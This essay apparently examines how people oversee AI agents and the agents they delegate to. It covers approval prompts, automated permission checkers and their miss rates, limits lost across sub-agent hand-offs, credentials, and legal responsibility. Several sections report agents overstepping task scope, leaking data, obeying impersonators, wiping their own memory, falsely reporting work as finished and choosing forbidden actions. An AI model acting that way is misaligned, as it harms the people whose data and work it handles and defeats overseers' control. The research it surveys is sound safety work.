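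The agent provided some of the oversight itself by stopping to ask for clarification. It did this more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Agents often overlook missing information in clarification experiments, so frequent questions don't show that the agent asked at the right moments, as Anthropic also points out. The agent's most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). Only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before an action.

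Anthropic warns that these habits may not carry over to other fields, because programmers can test an agent's work by running it. The research leader has no similar test for a letter to a student.

### What a laboratory's checks missed

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing coding agents on its ordinary work. Passi and Singh distinguish steering an agent before a run, monitoring it during the run and auditing it afterwards. The laboratory team mostly set repeatable tasks and examined the results, so the report's monitoring example shows what a scientist could look for, not how someone supervised a live run.

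In deciding how to steer the agent, the team debated how much of the method to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the goal, the data and the desired output, and left the agent to fill in the rest with its own assumptions. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps and ready-made code for handling the data. The supervisor worried that this could "smuggle a solution" into the instructions, so that a success would be weak evidence of the agent's ability. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt, but the maximal one cost more to run. More detailed steering can prevent mistakes the scientist foresees, but she has to do more of the work herself and can still leave out a detail that matters.

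In the monitoring example, the agent had to label video of walking fruit flies to show when a leg was on the ground and when it was in the air. The lead researcher could see within seconds if something had gone badly wrong by looking at a plot of the left and right front legs, which should move in alternation. But if every label were off by one frame, the code would still run and the plot would still look plausible. An agent can cause this error by carelessly moving data between Python, which numbers items from zero, and MATLAB, which numbers them from one.

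In the auditing case, the agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Its answers were within the permitted tolerance, so a check of the output alone would have passed them. When the team examined its method, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to be close to the average. Like the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow, the agent got the right answer for the wrong reason. The audit caught this only after the run had finished. The delay did no harm in a test, but if the agent had been sending a letter, the letter would already have gone out.

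The scientists needed to know how flies walk and why each fly counts separately, and they could not have learned that from an approval button. Similarly, the research leader can easily tell whether a letter to a student is kind, but she can't tell from the letter alone that the agent took the deadline from another student's file. The approval request should show her where the deadline came from so that she can judge it.

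### When software does the approving

Since 14 August, new sessions of Anthropic's coding agent on most of its individual and team plans have used the automated check by default. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. The maker of Cursor, another coding tool, has done something similar. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's check blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats are interrupted.

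Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a check that is itself a language model. It receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, and decides whether the user authorised those actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't argue for approval. In one case, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches, or separate lines of work, from a shared server. The check should block this, because the user might have meant only the copies on their own computer.

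This can improve tracking because what happens depends on what the user asked for. If the user had named the branches on the server, the check could have let the deletion through. A tired person who approves everything would click the same way whatever the command, so their approval doesn't depend on the request. With the check, the user's request also counts as much at the three-hundredth action as at the first.

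The check can still misjudge what the user wanted. An early version let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. Its standard rules also deal mainly with destruction, leaks, security and shared systems. They don't cover the research leader's duty to her students, so the check would let through a third refusal to a student unless she or the deployer added a rule about it. The check therefore mostly serves reasons that nearly all users share, and her agenda still has to supply the others.

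Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with human approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But a model graded the harm, and the people who chose the automated check may have been doing different work, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

The effect on tracing is less favourable. The tracing condition doesn't require anyone to understand every action. A user who knows roughly how often the check fails, and chooses it for work where she could tolerate a failure, may therefore meet the condition better than a tester who approved a dangerous command without taking it in. But when the check is the default, users don't have to make that choice. Anthropic shows them a notice about the change, although people can click through a notice as easily as through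 a permission request.

Automated checking also removes a way for people to learn about the agent. Someone who reads its requests gradually learns what it tends to try, and may be the only person who knows both that and the project it is working on. People lose little of this understanding if they had already stopped reading the requests. Otherwise, there may no longer be anyone who has seen a particular action before it causes harm. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

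### Where approval is worth asking for

A delegator who wants her approvals to be meaningful should save them for decisions she can judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that confining Anthropic's coding agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, cut its permission requests by 84%. The remaining requests are more likely to get her attention.

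Plans are a good place to start, because they can reveal a pattern that no single action shows. If the secretary agent proposes on Monday to fill the week's meeting slots first come, first served, the leader can see at once that her students will lose out. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 developers and found that they already planned work with their agents as well as reviewing it afterwards.

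Long plans may also need checks along the way. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that schedules checks by weighing the time an interruption takes against the time needed to redo work after an error. In their experiment, 81% of the 48 participants preferred the scheduled checks to a single check at the end, and participants finished tasks 13.5% faster with them. Scheduling checks to save time is sensible when the agent can redo the work, but not when a mistake is permanent.

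*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends that a person confirm a step before the agent takes it if a mistake there would be permanent. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled were irreversible, so in many jobs a person could review every irreversible action. But emailing a customer counted as irreversible, and the secretary agent sends emails all day. The leader would have to reserve her approval for emails whose damage she couldn't repair with a second one, such as a reply to a formal complaint. The software could hold each of the others for an hour before sending it, so she could still cancel it.

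An agent should also ask before it changes the scope of its task, because permissions often won't prevent this. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed a programmer who had asked an agent to change one project and had given it access to a whole workspace. The agent changed other projects too, without exceeding its permissions. After another programmer refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working, and the programmer couldn't tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. When the leader refuses a request, she should therefore make clear whether she is ruling out one action or the whole approach. If she doesn't let the agent send a collaborator the manuscript, she probably doesn't want it to email a summary of the results either.

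She can also test her own attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether the reviewer notices them. A colleague could occasionally add a letter that breaks her confidentiality rule to the approval queue, with sending disabled. If she approves it, she is probably getting too many requests, or requests with too little information.

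## Following reasons and authority when agents delegate to other agents

In sub-delegation, an agent with a large job hands parts of it to other agents, which may hand on parts of theirs. Even if the leader approved the plan, her reasons have to reach agents she didn't choose and may not know exist.

### How an agent hands work on

Suppose she asks the secretary agent to organise a one-day workshop for twelve outside researchers. The agent starts one sub-agent to find a date, another to write the invitations and a third to draft the programme from the group's files. As the coordinating agent, it writes their instructions, decides which files and tools each gets, waits for their answers and merges them.

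Sub-agents usually have only the information that the coordinating agent gives them. *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system of agents that write computer-checked mathematics. Each sub-agent in that system has no access to the coordinating agent's conversation. It works from the instructions, notes and files it receives, and runs on a model that the coordinating agent picks. The rules for coordinating agents in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for sub-delegation, therefore require every sub-agent's prompt to be self-contained. In some designs, the coordinating agent receives only a final answer, without the steps behind it.

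This isolation helps because a sub-agent with a short conversation is less likely to need the summaries that lose instructions in a long run. But the coordinating agent now has to rewrite every limit the leader has set, and limits can be lost in that rewrite instead.

Four things can break at each hand-off:

| What breaks | How it might happen with the workshop |
|---|---|
| Reasons | The coordinating agent tells a sub-agent to "describe what the group will present" in the invitations, and leaves out that unpublished results are confidential. |
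| Authority | The sub-agent has to send twelve emails but receives access to the whole mailbox. |
| Understanding | The coordinating agent asks the university's own booking agent for a room, and nobody in the group knows what that agent does when two bookings clash. |
| Record | An invitation reveals a result, and the log shows which sub-agent sent it but not whose request the sub-agent was carrying out. |

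Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. For example, a sub-agent with exactly the right permissions can still reveal a confidential result if nobody told it the result was confidential.

### How a limit gets lost

Small losses at each hand-off add up quickly. If each hand-off preserves a limit with probability 0.95, the limit survives *n* hand-offs with probability 0.95^*n*, which is 77% for five hand-offs and 60% for ten. If the leader has set four such limits, the chance that all four survive five hand-offs is 0.95^20, or 36%.

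The 0.95 figure is made up for illustration, and multiplying the probabilities assumes that hand-offs are independent, meaning that a limit that has survived four rewrites is as likely to be lost in the next as a new one. More limits could survive in a real chain if the same model writes every hand-off and consistently keeps some kinds of limit and drops others. All the losses would then happen at the first hand-off, and 95% of limits would survive however long the chain is. Fewer could survive if each rewrite softens the wording a little, such as from "never" to "avoid where possible", because every hand-off would then make the next loss more likely.

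The calculation also treats a limit as either present or gone, but a limit can stay in the text and no longer be treated as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a reviewing agent notices that a summary can't go to an outside company because a security approval is missing. The hand-off note still mentions the approval, but only as a formality that shouldn't hold up the deadline, and the next agent asks to send the summary.

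The study covered 1,296 such cases with six model configurations. In each case, a model correctly identified the obstacle, a model wrote a hand-off note, and a model then chose what to do from the note without seeing the full policy. When the note stated the obstacle unchanged, the last agent never chose a forbidden action. When the note left the unresolved approval to the next agent, it no longer presented the obstacle as binding in 76.7% of cases, and the agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8%. Compressing the note through several simulated stages weakened the obstacle in this way more often (97.2%) but led to fewer forbidden actions (31.9%).

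These percentages don't measure how often limits fail in ordinary use, because the tasks were synthetic and the researchers deliberately created the conditions that weaken a limit. The last agent also had instructions to trust the note and not to treat a mere caveat as a reason to stop. The experiment does show that an agent can find a problem, pass on a note that mentions it, and still leave the next agent free to ignore it.

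The repairs are more useful to a delegator. Sun and colleagues gave agents 64 hand-off notes, most of them damaged, and the agents chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. When they added four facts to each note, forbidden actions fell to zero. The facts were that the action must stop, what is missing, who can supply it, and what to do in the meantime. When one fact at a time was left out, only omitting the instruction to stop changed the rate, raising it to 7%. The secretary agent's note about the invitations could read: "Do not describe unpublished results. The group has not agreed to release them, and only the leader can change that. Until then, use the project titles on our website."

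Telling the last agent to check for authorisation worked nearly as well, with forbidden actions in 1.6% of cases. But the notes were still as damaged as before, which someone who saw only the safe result would not know. Another agent that read one without that instruction would face the original problem again.

A tester can apply the counterfactual test to the whole chain by changing a reason at the top and seeing what changes at the bottom. Sun and colleagues suggest something similar for future work, pairing cases where a limit still holds with cases where something has legitimately lifted it. For example, the leader could release one result and keep the others confidential. If the invitations then mention only that result, her reason has reached the sub-agent. If they mention none, the sub-agent is still following the original rule, which she has since changed.

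An agent can receive a limit intact and still have no way of applying it. If three sub-agents each answer a third of the mail, each could turn down one student in a week, and none would count the two refusals that the secretary agent must report under the agenda. *SARC* (2026), a framework for building limits into agent systems, calls this decidability loss and proposes checking the limit at the deepest point in the chain that still has the necessary information. In this example, that point is the coordinating agent, so the sub-agents would have to clear refusals with it before sending them.

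### When authority spreads, and when agents obey the wrong person

Passing on too much permission is often the easiest option. In *MS-Eval*, sub-agents inherit the coordinating agent's tools and workspace permissions for the task unless a configuration file overrides them. The system for computer-checked mathematics assigns separate files to sub-agents working at the same time, but the software doesn't enforce this separation.

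In *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, Bucci and Lu distinguish capability (what a system can do) from authority (what it has the right to do). Professional norms help people keep the two apart, but in software someone has to build in the distinction. Otherwise the invitation sub-agent, which has the right only to send twelve emails, can also read a student's complaint.

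Agents may also accept instructions from someone who has no authority over them. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, set up six agents with email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and almost unrestricted control of their own virtual machines. Two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and four on Kimi K2.5. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make them fail. Nearly all of the eleven resulting case studies describe failures, including leaked personal data, destructive commands, endless loops and false reports that work was finished.

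In several cases the agents carried out requests from people who weren't their owners. One researcher claimed to be in a hurry and asked an agent for a list of recent emails. It gave him 124 records, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine unrelated messages. Another researcher changed his display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent detected the impersonation in the channel where they had been talking, because his user ID was still the same. When he opened a new private channel under the false name, the agent accepted him as its owner and wiped its own memory and configuration files on his instructions.

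In the case closest to sub-delegation, a researcher persuaded an agent to help write a "constitution", a set of rules for the chat server, and to keep a link to the document in its memory. He could still edit the document and later added special days with their own rules. On one of these days, the agent was supposed to get other agents to shut down, and it tried to. It also sent the link to another agent unprompted, which gave an outsider a possible way to influence an agent he had never persuaded of anything.

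These agents did respond to human reasons, but often to those of whoever had spoken to them most recently or most urgently. Shapira and colleagues attribute this partly to the agents having no reliable representation of whom they serve and who else their actions affect. The problem is harder in a chain of agents, because a sub-agent may have no contact with the owner and so nothing to compare a suspicious message with.

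Contact between agents also helped in one case, when an agent that had refused a researcher's request to move a file warned another that had agreed to it, and the two settled on a more cautious policy. Shapira and colleagues set out to show that such failures can happen and didn't estimate how often they do. Their agents were early prototypes with very few restrictions, so a commercial product might do much better.

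### What the coordinating agent doesn't know

A coordinating agent has to judge what its sub-agents can do and when to believe them. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested this with four models from 2025. Each model looked up facts such as the publication years of books and countries' growth rates. It either searched the web itself or coordinated sub-agents that ran on the same model and did the searching.

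| Who searched | Facts from before the model's training ended | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 77% correct | 75% correct |
| Sub-agents, for every fact | 77% | 66% |
| Sub-agents, when the coordinating agent chose to use them | 74% | 64% |

Delegation reduced accuracy the most where the coordinating agent had the least relevant information. On questions about recent growth rates, GPT-5 got 89% right by itself and 35% when it had to use sub-agents.

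In one run, the coordinating agent had to find the date of a new book, *The Calamity Club*, but wrongly assumed it was a film and told the sub-agent to look for one. In another, a sub-agent couldn't open a World Bank page but didn't report the problem, so the coordinating agent kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. A third coordinating agent received the correct year for a novel but rejected it in favour of the wrong year it remembered. Telling sub-agents to report failed searches brought only limited gains.

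Newer models may coordinate better. But these agents shared a model and a simple task, which should make them easy to judge. The university's booking agent may run on a different model, under instructions that neither the leader nor her agent has seen. The leader can't learn much about how the booking agent will handle a request from working with the secretary agent.

The record may not help her find out afterwards. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a log that shows an agent's call to an outside service but not that another agent had assigned the task. Asking the agents what happened is a poor substitute. In *Audit Without Verification*, Arslan (2026) simulated a supply chain of six agents, planted a fault at one step, and had each agent file a report that could name the step it suspected. A separate model then read the reports and decided where the fault had entered.

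This auditor mostly repeated the agents' accusations. In one set of chains, when no agent had named the right step, the auditor found it in only 4.1% of cases, compared with 60.3% when it read the original documents instead. Random guessing among the five possible steps would have been right 20% of the time. The experiment didn't support Arslan's other prediction, that agents would raise the alarm less when they shared responsibility for doing so, and that this effect would grow in longer chains. The results are therefore evidence that the auditor accepted the agents' blame uncritically, but not that agents in a group neglect their duties as people sometimes do.

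### A proposal for the whole chain

The most detailed design for dealing with these problems is in Google DeepMind's *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, February 2026), which treats delegation as a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability as well as work. The paper doesn't report any tests of its framework.

The delegation procedure begins with splitting the task. The delegator, human or AI, considers how serious and reversible a failure would be and how easy the result would be to check. Under a rule called contract-first decomposition, an agent may hand over a piece of work only if there is a precise way to verify the outcome. Otherwise, it splits the piece further until each part can be verified with the available checks, such as automated tests or formal proofs. The delegator can skip the procedure for quick, low-risk tasks, since it would take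 more effort than they are worth.

Agents and people then bid for the pieces in a market. The delegator verifies their certificates of skill and weighs cost, speed, quality and privacy. The winning bidder's contract sets out how the delegator will check the work, how often the bidder must report progress and how much it may decide for itself, including whether it may delegate further. It also protects the bidder, for example with compensation if the delegator cancels.

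The framework limits authority through privilege attenuation. An agent that delegates part of its task passes on only the permissions that part needs, which can be as narrow as reading certain rows of a database. Other rules govern which permissions an agent may grant at all. If an agent's reputation suddenly drops or its behaviour looks suspicious, the system cancels its permissions throughout the delegation chain.

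Verification works backwards through the chain of delegation. If agent A delegates to B, and B delegates part of the work to C, B checks C's work and sends A a signed statement about it along with its own result. A checks B's own work and whether B verified C's part properly. Liability follows the contracts in the same way. If C's mistake causes A a loss, A holds B liable, and B has to seek compensation from C.

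A long chain could still leave the user with nobody to hold liable, so Tomašev and colleagues add "liability firebreaks". At these points an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human for new authority.

The design handles authority and record-keeping well, because each hand-off narrows the permission and produces a signed statement. It is weakest at tracking the leader's distal reasons. Contract-first decomposition assumes that the whole is in order if every part passes its check, but some reasons apply only to the whole. Splitting the correspondence into smaller, more checkable parts would make a week of refusals to students harder to notice, unless somebody also wrote a check for the whole week's replies.

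Tomašev and colleagues also point out that agents tend to carry out any request that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a slight misunderstanding can pass down a long chain without any agent questioning it. They want agents to stop and challenge a request that is technically safe but ambiguous in context. That would help, but only if the agents notice the ambiguity, and in tests with vague instructions they often don't.

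The framework handles liability by having agents deposit money in advance, which the system can use if the work turns out badly. The deposit might compensate the leader for a ruined workshop, but it wouldn't satisfy the tracing condition, because everyone could receive their money without any person having understood what the agents were able to do.

### What a signed credential proves

Some proposals deal only with proving who authorised what. They give the agent a credential, which is a signed statement that names the delegator, the agent and the permitted actions, usually with an expiry date. A service such as a mail server or database checks the signature and whether the request is permitted before carrying it out.

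*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) explains why a user's authority is harder to follow when several agents are involved. The coordinating agent summarises the user's task and gives part of it to a sub-agent. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. The tool can identify the program making the call, but nothing connects the call to what the user authorised. The paper calls this the transitive delegation problem.

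One remedy is a kind of access token called a macaroon, to which an agent can add restrictions before passing it on. The secretary agent could turn its own permission to send mail into a permission to send at most twelve messages, to the twelve people on the list, before Friday. If *S*₀ is the set of actions the leader has authorised, each later agent receives a subset of the previous set, so that *S*₀ ⊇ *S*₁ ⊇ *S*₂ and so on. Ordinary software can enforce this at every step, provided the mail server understands the restrictions. The limits on authority therefore needn't weaken with each hand-off, as limits written in prose may.

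*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* reports broad agreement among the early proposals that a credential should preserve the whole delegation chain, narrow the scope at each step, apply to one task and leave evidence for an audit. The proposals have no settled way to describe a task precisely enough for a machine to enforce and plainly enough for the user to understand.

Even a valid credential can state that a system may perform a class of actions without capturing the purposes and conditions behind the permission, as Bucci and Lu point out. The mail server can confirm that the sub-agent may write to these twelve people, but not that the letters leave out unpublished results, or that the leader would still want them sent if she knew that two of the guests had just become competitors. Bucci and Lu recommend checking the permission when the agent acts, not just when it starts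 work. This could catch a change of mind by the leader, though she might still revoke the permission a moment too late.

Credentials would help more with some of the failures that Shapira and colleagues found than with others. Requiring the owner's signature would probably have stopped the researcher who only changed his display name. It would have done much less against the false constitution, because there the agent used its own legitimate access for somebody else's purposes, and every credential it presented could have been genuine.

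### Whether the first delegator's choice is enough

One might reply that none of this threatens human control. The leader chose to start the first agent, however many others take part. Agents have no authority of their own, so they act only on hers. Perhaps we can trace their actions to her choice, as we trace the drunk driver's crash to his decision to drink.

The argument does show that a person started the chain. But the tracing condition also requires that this person understand what the system can do, as the drunk driver understood what drinking and driving can lead to. Suppose one leader knows that her agent will use sub-agents, has limited their permissions and has tried the arrangement on a copy of her mailbox. Another has left a setting called "advanced tasks" switched on and has no idea that other agents exist. Both started a chain, but only the first made a choice that covers much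 of what happens further down it. Even her choice doesn't show that the tracking condition is met, since the agents may have stopped responding to her reasons at the first hand-off.

Relying on her choice alone could also be unfair. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) observes that a coordinating agent has nominal authority but sees little of how its sub-agents reason, while a sub-agent controls the action but lacks the wider context. When nobody has both authority and control, the blame can fall on a nearby human who couldn't have prevented the failure. Borrowing from Madeleine Elish, the paper calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact.

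*Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) divides responsibility among the agents by formula. If α_*j* is the share of control passed on at hand-off *j*, between 0 and 1, then agent *j* has the responsibility weight *w_j* = α₁α₂…α_*j*(1 − α_*j*₊₁), and the last agent's weight is the product of all the shares. For example, if the leader passes on 0.9 of the control and the secretary agent passes on 0.8 of what it received, the secretary agent's weight is 0.18 and the sub-agent's is 0.72.

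The paper states that the weights add up to one, but these add up to 0.9 because the formula leaves out the leader, who holds the other 0.1. Including her corrects the sum, but the approach is still flawed because her share would shrink as she handed over more control, reaching zero if she handed over everything. A careless delegator could then reduce her responsibility by being more careless. Baum and colleagues reject the assumption that responsibility is a fixed quantity to divide up, and hold that several parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm.

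But Baum and colleagues' own account covers only one delegator who supervises one or more agents. It might just about cover a leader whose secretary agent uses only sub-agents that the leader controls. It does not cover agents that negotiate with one another, or cases where several people share oversight. Baum and colleagues think the cycle of writing, running and inspecting an agenda could accommodate several delegators, but they find it harder to extend their analysis of responsibility, which would then be spread across several relationships and the agents' interactions with one another.

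In the workshop example, the only suitable room is taken by a student seminar. The secretary agent asks the university's booking agent whether the seminar could move, and the booking agent cancels it because its agenda gives priority to events with outside guests. The secretary agent's agenda covers the leader's students but doesn't mention this seminar. Each agent has followed its instructions, yet neither the leader nor the bookings office would have chosen the result. Baum and colleagues treat reasons as the delegator's own because of her role, but this outcome came from the reasons of two roles combined and can't be attributed to either role alone. They also hold the delegator answerable because she could have taken precautions earlier, but here the leader could have done so only in the secretary agent's agenda.

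Baum and colleagues mention shared agendas and joint inspection as possible solutions but don't work them out. In the meantime, the leader can state in her agenda whether the agent may delegate, to which agents, and which of her limits it must pass on word for word. She can also have the agent show her any arrangement with an outside agent before it becomes final. She would then at least have heard about the seminar in time to find another room.

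## Finding who in the chain understands enough

The leader can write such limits only if she knows the agents well enough to see which limits they need. Tracing also requires someone who understands both the agent and their own responsibility for it. But the necessary facts are usually spread across several companies and people, and it takes some work to find out whether anyone knows enough of them.

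### What each party knows and can change

| Party | Usually knows | Can change | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | How it trained the model, how the model did in tests, which failures recur | The model, and what it learns about whose instructions prevail | What a customer's agent is for and whom it affects |
| Deployer | The agent's tools, memory, permissions and standing instructions | All of these, and when the agent must ask for approval | Why the model behaves as it does, and what each user owes to other people |
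| User | The task, what is at stake, and the local setting | The agenda, the access she grants, and whether to use the agent at all | The model's known failures and, often, the standing instructions |

Suppose a student, Mira, writes to the leader that she will miss a seminar because of a hospital appointment. The model's developer has found in tests that the model sometimes mentions details from earlier conversations where they don't belong. The deployer has given the secretary agent a single memory for all correspondents, so it doesn't have to ask the same thing twice. The leader knows that nobody else in the group is allowed to hear about Mira's health. None of these facts is alarming alone, but together they mean the agent might tell the seminar's organiser why Mira isn't coming. The developer has never heard of Mira, the deployer doesn't know what is in the letters, and the leader doesn't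 know about the tests or the shared memory.

Users can also shape an agent. Kuilman and colleagues suggest that the more an assistant adapts to one person, the more its faults trace back to that person, while the faults of a standard product trace back to the designer who chose its behaviour. If the leader had spent months encouraging her agent to write chattier letters, she would have contributed to the leak. But she could have done that without learning about the shared memory, so shaping an agent is poor evidence that a user understands it.

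### What the parties tell one another

The leader could try to read up on her agent. Staufer and colleagues recorded what the makers of thirty widely used agents had made public by 31 December 2025, including eight items on safety for each agent. They found no information for 135 of the 240 safety items. The missing share was 44% for chat products and 66% for platforms that businesses use to build their own agents. Claude Code was the only agent with public information on all eight items, and two others had information on only one.

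For 25 of the agents, the makers had published no results from their own safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about outside testing. Only four had a system card (a report on a system's risks and how the company tested for them) that covered the agent itself. A card for the underlying model is less useful to the leader because it can't cover the tools and memory that the deployer adds later, and the memory is part of the reason Mira's secret is at risk.

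These figures cover only public information. A company may have run tests without publishing them, and a large customer may be able to see the results under contract. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the thirty sent substantive comments. A university has a better chance of getting answers than a single professor.

Staufer and colleagues' case study of HubSpot's Breeze shows how knowledge is divided in a business product. Companies use Breeze to build agents by filling in templates. Breeze automatically selects an OpenAI model, and the business decides which actions need approval. HubSpot has had an outside firm try to break into the system, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. They conclude that HubSpot can't anticipate every use of the platform and the business can't inspect how the model behaves. They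 also suggest this could help, because parties that can't rely on one another may build more robust safeguards. That seems plausible for a company with a security team, but less so for a research group.

Developers also lack knowledge of how their customers' agents behave. When customers run agents through Anthropic's API, Anthropic has no reliable way to link their requests into sessions. For its February study, it therefore had Claude classify 998,481 tool calls one at a time. Some retrieved patients' medical records, and others placed cryptocurrency trades. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the trades really went through, and it believed many apparent data thefts were tests. It also couldn't see whether a person checked an agent's work afterwards. Anthropic can follow a whole run of its own coding agent, for which it is both developer and deployer.

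The leak about Mira would be hard to see in single calls. In one call the agent reads a message from a student, and in another it writes to a seminar organiser. Both look like ordinary office work. To see anything wrong, someone would have to connect the two calls and know that the appointment is private. Linking requests would help, but it would also give the developer a fuller view of the leader's correspondence, which she may not want. Anthropic says any such method should preserve privacy.

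### What each component promises the next

If no party understands the whole chain, one might instead ask what each has undertaken to do. In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) takes this approach, using promise theory to trace responsibility through systems of independent parts. The theory defines a promise as any signal of what something will do, so a door handle's shape counts as a promise that it will open the door. Its basic rule is that no part can make a promise on behalf of another.

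Burgess separates the model from the software around it. The software sends the model a desired outcome and a list of available tools. The model promises only to reply with text, which may recommend using a tool, and it has no memory of earlier exchanges. The software then decides whether to act on the reply. Each tool promises to do its advertised job as well as it can within its access controls, and the software has to decide whether to accept the result. The model's lack of memory helps explain Anthropic's difficulty, since the customer's software connects the steps of a run.

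Burgess concludes from this that whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it, which he calls the "Downstream Principle". For example, if the model drafts a letter that mentions the hospital, the deployer's software didn't have to send it. He gives the agent's owner ultimate responsibility for the agent, and the end user final responsibility for choosing to use the whole chain. Terms and conditions also make the user responsible for using tools safely, except for serious bugs.

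The analysis is useful for showing where someone could add a check. For example, the deployer could use software to search outgoing letters for medical details, however good the model's developer says the model is. The analysis also shows why it is a mistake, though a common one, for a deployer to advertise an agent as "safe" when it cannot guarantee how somebody else's model will behave.

It is less convincing about the user, because being able to refuse is of little use to someone who can't tell when she should. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues hold that a person's responsibility should not exceed their authority to control a system, and that their authority should not exceed their ability. The leader has the authority to stop using the agent but lacks the ability to see that its memory is a reason to stop. Kuilman and colleagues similarly argue that paying for a service and accepting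 its licence terms doesn't give someone the capacity to carry responsibility for it.

Burgess observes that people often accept such terms with little thought and long before anything goes wrong. He also acknowledges that it may sometimes be impossible to connect a decision to any particular human, and imagines that society could treat agents first as artefacts, then as minors, and eventually as responsible individuals. Treating agents this way wouldn't satisfy the tracing condition, whether or not it made good law.

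### Whose instructions prevail

The leader also needs to know how much her instructions count. Model developers publish rules for this, and OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, on 29 October. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the division of authority. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work subject to both. OpenAI uses "developers" to mean companies that build on its models, which are the deployers in the table above. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* describes the same ranking in an earlier version.

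Her agenda therefore ranks below the deployer's standing instructions, which she may never have seen. If the deployer has told the agent to give helpful explanations whenever it declines an invitation, that instruction could conflict with her wish to keep Mira's reason private. The model would have to decide whether the two instructions really conflict, and she would not know there was anything to resolve.

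*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds the chain of command essentially unchanged, but some of the details matter to a delegator. OpenAI has moved the principle that a model should control and communicate its side effects from the highest level, which nobody else can override, to one that users can explicitly override. Mowshowitz regrets this, although it may change little in practice. A new rule forbids models from getting around a restriction by delegating the forbidden action. Another requires them to treat side effects as real even if the task looks like a test, unless someone has explicitly told them otherwise. This is sensible given the uncertainty Anthropic describes, because the model may be no better than its developer at telling a test from a real office.

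Under the revised Spec, the model may also point out something a user might regret, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has made. This is close to having the agent send the leader a separate note about what it thinks she would prefer.

She can learn from the Spec what OpenAI is aiming for, but her agent may behave differently. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

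Anthropic's equivalent is the constitution it published in January 2026. Under it, the model should generally trust Anthropic most, then "operators" (the companies that build on the model), then users, but this isn't a strict ranking. Operators may restrict what the model does for users, but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Whatever the operator's instructions, the model should tell users what it can't help them with, even if it can't explain why. So the leader should at least find out that a restriction exists. Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec's rules of action with the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue. Users can look up a rule more easily, but good character might handle unforeseen cases better. With either company's models, the leader would still have to test what happens when her instructions conflict with the deployer's.

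### Duties under the EU AI Act

Company rules bind only the company's own products, but the law could make somebody responsible for understanding the whole chain. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) found no governance framework specifically for agents in the European Union or the United States. The only one it found was Singapore's, from IMDA. In the EU, agents fall under the general AI Act, adopted in 2024.

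The Act uses some of the same words differently. Its "provider" of an AI system is whoever puts the system on the market under their own name, which would usually be the company that sells the secretary agent. The model's developer is also a provider, but of a "general-purpose AI model". The Act's "deployer" is whoever uses the system under their own authority, which here would be the university. Someone who uses an agent for private purposes, like the retired man selling his sofa, is not a deployer and has none of a deployer's duties.

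Providers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on those models enough documentation to understand what the models can and can't do. This duty took effect in August 2025, although providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The duty covers the first step in the chain, from developer to product company, but doesn't give the leader a right to see the documentation.

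The duties on the next step are stricter, but they cover only uses that the Act classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants or marking exams. The provider must supply instructions that describe the system's limitations and foreseeable risks. The deployer must follow those instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The oversight duty comes close to the tracing condition because it requires particular people who can understand the system and act on what they understand.

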